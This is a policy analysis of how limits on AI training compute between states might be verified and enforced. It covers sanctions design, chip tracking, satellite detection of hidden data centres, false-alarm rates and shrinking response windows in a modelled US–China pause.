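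This removed the need for a coalition but still left the decision to individual governments. Iran exceeded the agreed stock of enriched uranium in July 2019, a year after the United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. Britain, France and Germany did not give notice under the procedure until August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. They offered a delay if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The parties reached no deal, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

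By the time of the notice, Iran had built up more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the agreed ceiling of 3.67 per cent, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Because the penalty was all or nothing, the three governments could do little about the first small breach except threaten to end the agreement. After the sanctions returned, Russia and China refused to recognize them, and Iran ended its latest inspection arrangement with the IAEA.

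### Automatic or discretionary sanctions

An automatic sanction follows a specified trigger without a further decision. It helps with all three obstacles, because no government has to choose to take on the burden of punishing, act first or resist an attractive compromise. In Myerson's terms, it strengthens resolve. But if the trigger is an alarm, the sanction also follows every false alarm, even when everybody has good reason to think it false.

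Suppose the monitor is the usual one, the gain from cheating is 2, and there are three ways of responding to alarms. An automatic rule imposes a penalty after every alarm. A careful committee looks at other evidence and acts on 70 per cent of true alarms but only 20 per cent of false ones. A political committee decides according to what else its members want from the suspect, and acts on 30 per cent of alarms, whether true or false.

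| Who responds | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected loss of a compliant party |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| Careful committee | 5.9 | 0.06 |
| Political committee | 14.8 | 0.22 |

The careful committee is best for compliant parties if it can impose a penalty of 5.9. If the heaviest available penalty is 5, only the automatic rule deters cheating. The political committee has no advantage, since it needs a penalty more than three times as heavy as the automatic rule does and protects nobody. The case for discretion depends on whether those who exercise it have information beyond the alarm and act on it. In the EU case, the Commission used extra information, but some of it concerned the suspects' political and economic difficulties rather than whether they had broken the rule.

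The reliability of an automatic procedure also depends on the party that can start it. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran, more than two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. Most members of the Security Council replied that it no longer had the right to do so, and the attempt failed. If it had succeeded, a government that had abandoned the agreement could have punished Iran whether or not Iran complied. Letting any one party start the procedure makes it less likely that nobody will act, but more likely that sanctions will be imposed without good cause.

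The parties can combine the two approaches if the first step is reversible. For instance, an alarm could automatically move the suspect's deposit into escrow, where neither side can use it, while inspectors investigate. If the inspectors confirm 90 per cent of real breaches and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of false alarms, a deposit of about 4.5 deters a breach worth 2. A compliant party then expects to lose only 0.01 per period, apart from the cost of having its money tied up. The violator can't profit from a long inquiry, and the victim doesn't have to persuade anyone to start a sanction.

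This works only for penalties that the parties can return, such as money or suspended trade benefits. They can't undo an attack on a factory or a data centre, so it would be reckless to let an alarm trigger one automatically. For severe sanctions, the trigger should be a published finding by neutral observers of the kind Myerson recommends, issued after the suspect has had a chance to answer. The sanction could then take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. If the observers can also waive the penalty, as the Commission could in 2016, the parties should let them do so only if there is doubt that the breach occurred or was deliberate.

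## How well training compute can be observed

A party could breach a cap on training compute in a data centre that inspectors visit every week or in a secret one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides prevention into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that a party has hidden. Each task has its own kinds of alarm.

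| Where the chips are | What a breach looks like | What might raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre | A training run exceeds the cap, perhaps under another description | A power reading or a repeat of the calculation that doesn't match the party's report |
| Supply chain | New chips go to an undeclared site | Chips missing from a register, or trade records that disagree |
| Undeclared data centre | A training run above the cap that nobody reports | A satellite image, an unusual electricity load or a whistleblower |

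*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate with inspectors a breach in itself. Inspectors can prove that they were kept out of a building much more easily than they can prove a FLOP total.

### Counting operations in a declared data centre

Inspectors don't yet have a trustworthy counter that records every operation in a training run, so they would have to estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed the chips actually achieved. The ten thousand chips in the first section's example would reach 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days only if they never waited for data or for each other. If they achieved between 30 and 45 per cent of their rated speed, the total would be between 2.6 and 3.9 × 10^25. With a cap of 3 × 10^25, the inspectors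 couldn't tell whether the party had complied. Power meters would help, but Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's efficiency and power use from its description as an open research problem.

Rated speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. The figure is about half that with 16-bit numbers. A treaty therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

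Inspectors could instead estimate compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. But engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the six operations to eight. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations. A run that takes 9 × 10^24 without the repeated work would take 1.2 × 10^25 with it. If the agreement doesn't say whether repeated work counts, the two sides could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the run broke the cap.

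Honest disputes of this kind cluster near the limit. Whichever way the parties count, a run of 2 × 10^24 complies and a run of 5 × 10^25 doesn't. Disputes over whether to include failed runs, small trials or later fine-tuning also cluster near the limit. The parties can settle the definitions in advance, but measurement error will remain. Suppose an estimate is typically off by 25 per cent (one standard deviation). To keep false alarms to 2 per cent for a party exactly at the cap, inspectors must set the alarm threshold about 51 per cent above the cap. They would then catch a 20 per cent overrun only about one time in seven, but a threefold overrun about 98 per cent of the time.

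Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or layers, of checking large uses of compute:

- security features inside the chips;
- external devices that record the data passing between chips;
- external sensors that record physical signs such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

A study based on the literature and 18 expert interviews concludes that each of six verification layers could eventually verify compliance on its own. The first three need substantial research, and for now violators could probably get around them. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks staff for their loyalty.

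Each added layer is also another source of false alarms. Suppose each of the six has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent. If the parties act on any single alarm, they catch 98 per cent of breaches but have a false alarm in 26 per cent of periods. If they act only when at least two layers raise an alarm, they catch 89 per cent and have a false alarm in about 3 per cent, which is better on both counts than using one layer. It is doubtful that the errors are independent, though, because loyal staff could cause both whistleblowing and interviews to fail.

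Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Existing hardware is enough for some other agreements, such as those that pool resources for a shared goal. Because a government can't reliably see from outside what another country's chips are computing, Harack and colleagues propose installing purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, which both sides would check, to analyse the results without exposing secrets. This arrangement might ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections.

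Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, because in the worst case inspectors could cut the power to the whole building. That would stop a forbidden run, but inspectors would have to notice the run first, and after a false alarm an owner who had complied would bear the cost of the shutdown.

### Following new chips

A few firms control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC makes most of the chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, however low the cap. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.

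Experience with American export controls is less encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 of these. To estimate the rest, Epoch had to assume a detection rate. It chose a median of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. Epoch also made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and the volume each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. This rough agreement gives the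 assumed rate some support, although the top of each method's interval is about nine or ten times the bottom.

Epoch also assumes that about 80 per cent of what is alleged is accurate. This doesn't imply a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, because calculating that rate would require knowing how many buyers were honest and how many of those investigators wrongly suspected.

Evidence of chip smuggling can be ambiguous, as one of the largest suspected cases shows. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's records of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China. Trade statistics are also ambiguous. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia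 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade records can also disagree for other reasons.

Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so American investigators get little help there. An agreed limit might be easier to police because both governments would have promised to help, but that advantage would disappear if a government itself organized the diversion of chips.

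### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail here first as the cap falls. They measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above that size if nobody is trying to hide them.

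The main sign of a large AI data centre is its cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square metres but may need large cooling towers, and few buildings that small have any. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as data centres get smaller, and even a steady 10 MW load could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

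The 10 MW figure comes from one test of a computer program that recognizes data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, since a program that finds half of such sites would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites. If there were 20, a program that misses a tenth of such sites would still have a 12 per cent chance of finding them all.

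Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that analysts may be unable to find even very large sites (50 to 100 MW or more) unless they already know where to look. Suppose analysts examine a million buildings, five of which contain hidden data centres, and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the rest. They would have about 1,000 false alarms and at most five correct ones, so they would need other evidence before demanding an inspection.

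Images are more useful once analysts know about a site. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15, and it began removing the extra ones after public complaints. But estimates of the site's power from its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. An inspector estimating training compute from this range would start with a 2.5-fold uncertainty, before considering what the chips were doing.

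Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of the larger size would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than published research suggests.

To put an upper bound on what a party could hide, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

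These numbers appear to be H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent with a total of 20 million in that unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch did not trace individual chips but estimated total sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then used a statistical model to divide them among buyers. For Google's own chips alone, the estimate runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The 1.4 million difference is larger than the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre Epoch AI lists by computing power, which has about 1.1 million.

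Koopmanschap and Barten's traced share of 78 per cent may be slightly too low. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), in April 2026 Epoch removed about 1 million H100-equivalents that it had wrongly counted under "Other" owners. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the data from before this correction, the share rises to 82 per cent.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or what it does. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located the data centres that house 15 per cent of the total. Epoch's list has since grown to 96 sites, and the five with the most computing power together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. But the world's stock is growing too, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Epoch told 404 Media that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites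 below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. It may also be unclear who uses a known site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, marks Google DeepMind's use of that site as "speculative".

### How a fixed cap weakens

Whether inspectors need to find small sites depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with strict caps of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each cap if each chip ran at 40 per cent of its rated speed of 10^15 operations a second.

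| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A party would need a site of about 80,000 H100-equivalents to exceed the highest cap within a year, well above the size at which satellite detection seems to become unreliable. A site of about 80 H100-equivalents would be enough to exceed the lowest cap in the same time.

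A high cap is therefore easier to monitor, but it restrains less each year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a rate, so suppose the compute needed halves every year. After three years, a party that stays just below 10^25 FLOP can train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If the compute needed falls to a third every year, that model would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap then no longer prevents what the other side was worried about, even though the party has complied throughout.

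The parties can lower the cap to keep up, but they then have to detect smaller sites. A model that needs 80,000 H100-equivalents running for a year today would need only 8,000 after about three years at the slower rate, or two at the faster one. Chips also do more computing per watt over time. Epoch's figures for Google's Omaha site imply about 8,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 MW of electricity used for computing now, and about 22,900 by late 2028. A hidden site could therefore more than double its computing capacity without becoming easier to detect by its heat or electricity use.

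Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to split one training run across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to find small sites even under a high cap. Their conclusion that states could verify rules on data centre computations within a few years therefore depends on locating the data centres first, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that step to fail for small sites.

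### The missing false alarm rates

None of these assessments gives a measured false alarm rate for any method of monitoring training compute. The only measured detection rate is from the satellite test. Judgements that a rule is verifiable, or that a method is reliable, don't provide the values of p and q needed for the earlier calculations.

The nearest substitute for evidence on deliberately hidden breaches is the detection rate that Epoch assumed for smuggling. The next table combines the low end, median and high end of Epoch's range with invented false alarm rates of 1 and 5 per cent. The calculations apply Epoch's rate to a single period, although Epoch used it for the share of all smuggling that had come to light. As before, the gain from cheating is 2, the prior chance of a breach is 2 per cent, and δ is 0.9 for the suspensions.

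| p | q | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected loss of a compliant party | Chance of guilt after an alarm | Shortest suspension that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 62% | 2 periods |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.13 | 25% | 2 periods |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.08 | 34% | 7 periods |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 9% | 13 periods |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 22 | 0.22 | 17% | None |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 | 2.00 | 4% | None |

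Instead of the four-period suspension that worked in the earlier example, two periods could therefore be enough, or no suspension might work. The penalty needed to deter violations could be anywhere from 2.5 to 40, and the chance of guilt after a single alarm could be 4 per cent or 62 per cent.

Unless p is very low, not knowing q makes little difference to the size of the required penalty. When p is 0.25, raising q from 1 to 5 per cent increases that penalty by only a fifth, but makes the compliant party's expected loss six times as large. In the bottom row that loss is 2, the whole value of the agreement in the earlier examples. Governments could therefore choose a penalty that deters without knowing whether the agreement was worth signing.

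Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for tests in which specialists try to defeat the monitoring. In pilots at compliant sites, 59 checks without a false alarm would show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate q is below 5 per cent, if the errors are independent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 299 such checks. Detection rates are harder to measure because testers would have to stage breaches, probably with less time and money to hide them than a government would have.

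## Late detection and the time left to respond

In the earlier example of annual inspections, a party could profit from a breach even though inspectors were certain to find it, because they would find it late. A heavier penalty can make up for the delay, but only if the other parties can still impose it.

A *breakout* is a secret breach that gives the violator a decisive advantage before others can respond. The *response window* is the time in which a response can still deny the violator that advantage. If a breakout takes twelve months and the response takes two, an alarm in month eleven comes too late to help. For such breaches, the p in the earlier formulas must be the probability of an alarm early enough to act on.

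### Races that can end the game

Threats of future punishment work because a cheat must deal with the others again. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a game that may end before a cheat can be punished. In each round, two countries choose whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, arrives with a fixed probability in each round and ends the game. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to develop AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both bear the added risk of a catastrophe.

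Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 4, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. If AGI arrives in that round, accelerating has an expected gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the added risk reduces each country's expected payoff by less than 1.2, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is larger, each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, so the countries need monitoring more for reassurance than for deterrence.

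When the game repeats, both countries can threaten to accelerate permanently after any defection. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint leaves the countries better off than mutual acceleration in the meantime. They assume that countries always notice a defection by the next round, so their model has no detection rate or delay, although they say that punishment works only if countries can detect defection.

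Late detection would make a defecting country more likely to escape punishment, because AGI could arrive and end the game first. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the country's chance of escaping is 10 per cent, rising to 27 per cent if its rival takes three rounds to notice. With a 30 per cent chance of AGI per round, the figures are 30 and 66 per cent. The threat of punishment is weakest when AGI is close, which is also when the temptation to accelerate is greatest.

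*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring makes the rivalry worse. Only shared and accumulating dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, create conditions for cooperation. Root's abstract doesn't mention monitoring. But a pre-emptive strike is punishment before a breach, which in Myerson's terms is a failure of restraint. Governments have more reason to consider such a strike if they expect to learn of a breach too late.

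### What a ladder of warnings costs

Suppose that inspectors visit every three months and each visit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breach. The first alarm brings a warning, the second a modest loss of trade, and the third a response strong enough to stop a breakout. If the window for stopping a breakout is just over a year, it includes four visits. The chance that the strong response comes in time is then 31 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if the first alarm triggered it.

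If the window is just over six months, it includes only two visits. The strong response never comes in time, so its severity makes no difference. Acting on the first alarm would still stop three out of four breakouts. This weakens the case for waiting for a second alarm. That case was strongest when a breach did its damage slowly.

Warnings are still suitable for breaches that can't become decisive. Inspectors have time to ask questions if a declared data centre exceeds a cap by 10 per cent, but they may not if they discover a large undeclared one. The parties could therefore base their first response on how soon the suspected breach could lead to a breakout, and skip the warning if that could happen within a few months.

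### A model of a mutual pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a given window requires. In the paper, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. Each can then comply or secretly advance. The table gives the payoffs in the main example, with the leader's first, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

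| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but Gan builds them from assumptions about survival, power and cost. Surviving is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race to develop AI. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout, in which one races while the other pauses, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that races.

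Monitors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

If the violation is found in time, the other country can restart its own programme and get a payoff of 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It prefers to restart, so the threat is credible, and the violator's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0.

A country complies if the 2.5 it gets from the pause is at least as good as the gamble on a breakout. This requires

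m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed for deterrence. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, a finding takes about 31 months on average and has a 32 per cent chance of coming within the window.

Such a low chance of discovery is enough because a violator has more to lose than to gain. Compared with complying, it would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were discovered. At a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) roughly equals the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7).

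But a country that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. If a government valued success at 4 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50 per cent chance of discovery. Gan therefore distinguishes deterring breakouts from limiting how often they succeed. Keeping the success rate to 10 per cent would require about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many.

The two countries wouldn't pay for that much monitoring. Monitoring that produces m findings per month costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Even at that rate, which would use up the whole benefit of the agreement, an attempted breakout would succeed about half the time.

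### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins, but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and this slows as the gap closes. If u is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops, and research speed is constant,

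catch-up time ÷ initial lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

When u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress and the catch-up time is twice the lag. In the full model, where research speeds up, the share is 81 per cent.

During the pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. After two years, a follower that began to cheat would therefore do its own research at four times the original speed. Diffusion would not speed up, so the window would shrink by about half instead of three-quarters.

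| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than maintain enough monitoring to deter a breakout. The two options are equally good at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. If the countries instead kept monitoring at its original level, the chance of catching a breakout in time would fall from 32 per cent to about 17 per cent after two years, which is too low to deter one.

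Governments could easily miss this change, because neither side's AI would have become more capable. A fixed deadline for detection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find a breach within a year of its start. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests a deadline that gets shorter over time, or scheduling the restart earlier.

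### What changes the closing date

The next table shows how long the agreement can last if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
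| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of it | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | Never |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |

The example stops applying at 31.8 months. From then on, a breakout could not succeed before the restart scheduled for the end of the 36-month pause.

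Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The main example assumes an immediate response, so a warning that gives the suspect a month to reply would shorten the agreement as much as a month spent restarting a research programme.

Closer rivals have less time to respond to each other. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin an agreement.

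If the countries start with equal capability, a secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, so the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country makes in six months at full speed, no agreement is possible. If it equals 12 months of progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4. The closing date also falls, to month 10.8, if the leader expects 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, because the follower then gets less from the agreement and more from cheating.

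Equal safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. Gan's simulations suggest it could cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so breakout is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The shrinking window follows from growing compute and a fixed capability gap, but the date of 18.9 months depends heavily on invented payoffs and costs. Gan acknowledges that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The monitoring cost of 27 is also assumed, and it counts only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspections might reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

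The result depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In the scenario behind Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for a 36-month mutual pause. With those figures, the leader would rather let a violator win than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout at first. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart it becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

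The model also counts a follower as having won once it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulations, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes work on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's programme. If it can't, the leader has much more time to respond than the example suggests.

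The only sanction in the model is a return to the race. We can approximate other sanctions by changing the violator's payoff after discovery, assuming the other country is willing to impose them. A sanction that leaves the violator with 0.5 instead of 1.0 lowers the required chance of timely detection from 32 to 26 per cent and extends the agreement to about month 26. A milder sanction that leaves it with 2.0 raises the required chance to 58 per cent, and the agreement can't begin. A harsher sanction can therefore make up for slow detection while the window is open. For the same reason, a light first penalty is a poor response to an attempted breakout, even if the parties impose it immediately.

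### Adding false findings

Every finding in Gan's model is true. The calculations that follow add false ones and are not Gan's. Let q be the chance that a false finding restarts the race even though both countries comply, and p the chance that a finding restarts it in time after one country cheats. Compliance is then worth 2.5 − 1.5q, and an attempted breakout 3.2 − 2.2p. Deterrence requires

p ≥ (0.7 + 1.5q)/2.2.

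If q is 10 per cent, the required chance of timely detection rises from 32 to about 39 per cent. False findings also reduce the agreement's advantage over a race from 1.5 to 1.35, so the countries will pay for less monitoring even though they need more. The shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to about 9.8 months, and the closing date moves from month 18.9 to about month 8. If q is above about 16 per cent, the agreement can't begin at all.

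A monitor could easily exceed that figure. With the 5 per cent false alarm rate used in many of the earlier examples, quarterly checks over 36 months would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An agreement that restarted the race after every alarm would therefore fail in this example, however quickly the alarms came.

The parties can investigate before they restart, but an investigation uses up part of the window. If q is 10 per cent, acting at once requires a window of 9.8 months. An investigation that clears every false finding and confirms every true one would reduce this to 6.9 months plus the length of the investigation, so investigating first is better if it takes less than about 2.9 months. If such an investigation took one month, the agreement could last until month 14.8 instead of month 8. The leader could also prepare to restart while the inspectors work,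 so that the two delays overlap.

### When the window is a matter of days

If a later race is much faster, it may leave no time for an investigation. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers this danger in Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building computing capacity. Forethought compares the added chips to dry tinder because, if the agreement broke down, they would speed up an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI.

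By Forethought's reading of the plan, the total stock of compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and roughly 600 times as fast in 2040. Gan's assumption about compute and research speed implies a smaller factor, about 3.2 for each tenfold increase. The table applies both factors to an intelligence explosion that would otherwise last a year.

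| Growth in compute | Duration if each tenfold increase gives a factor of 5 | Duration with Gan's factor of about 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (by 2033) | 15 days | 37 days |
| 10,000-fold (by 2040) | 14 hours | 4 days |

Neither factor has been measured, and the choice between them matters less than the growth in compute. Even the lower factor leaves only a few days to respond by 2040. If the response window were 15 days and Gan's payoffs still applied, deterrence would require about 0.8 findings per month. Both countries would then pay for monitoring only if its cost fell to about a fourteenth of what Gan assumes.

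Forethought warns that even a few days' delay in detecting or answering a breach could be fatal. By then the violator might have finished, or it might have copied its models and methods elsewhere before the others could destroy its data centres, which is Plan A's main sanction. A government that spent those days deliberating because it was unsure what had happened could lose its chance to respond. Fear of this could also tempt a government to cheat first. As chips spread, more countries and companies could attempt a breakout, and they could immediately adopt any powerful methods that researchers had published but the agreement had banned.

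How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to end in disaster anyway, a faster one is only slightly worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, building up the chips creates a new danger.

Forethought tentatively favours the alternative of stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, a fixed stock of compute would stop the window from shrinking, because a secret programme that began in the second year would be no faster than one that began in the first. The window would also be longer than 12 months from the start, since that figure assumes a follower adds chips while it catches up. The parties could add chips later if they needed them, whereas governments would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. However, software leaks to hidden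 projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable with larger models whose reasoning people can read than with new methods that make the reasoning harder to follow.

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't stop the time left to respond from shrinking, because each party can keep collecting chips that it isn't yet allowed to use together. The parties would also have to limit the total stock of chips. To enforce that limit, inspectors would need to track new chips from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider much more feasible than finding small hidden data centres.

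## Proposed sanctions for breaking limits on training compute

As of early December 2026, the United States and China do not appear to have agreed on any limit on training compute, binding or otherwise, but they have agreed to talk. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new dialogue on advanced AI would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they also promise a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

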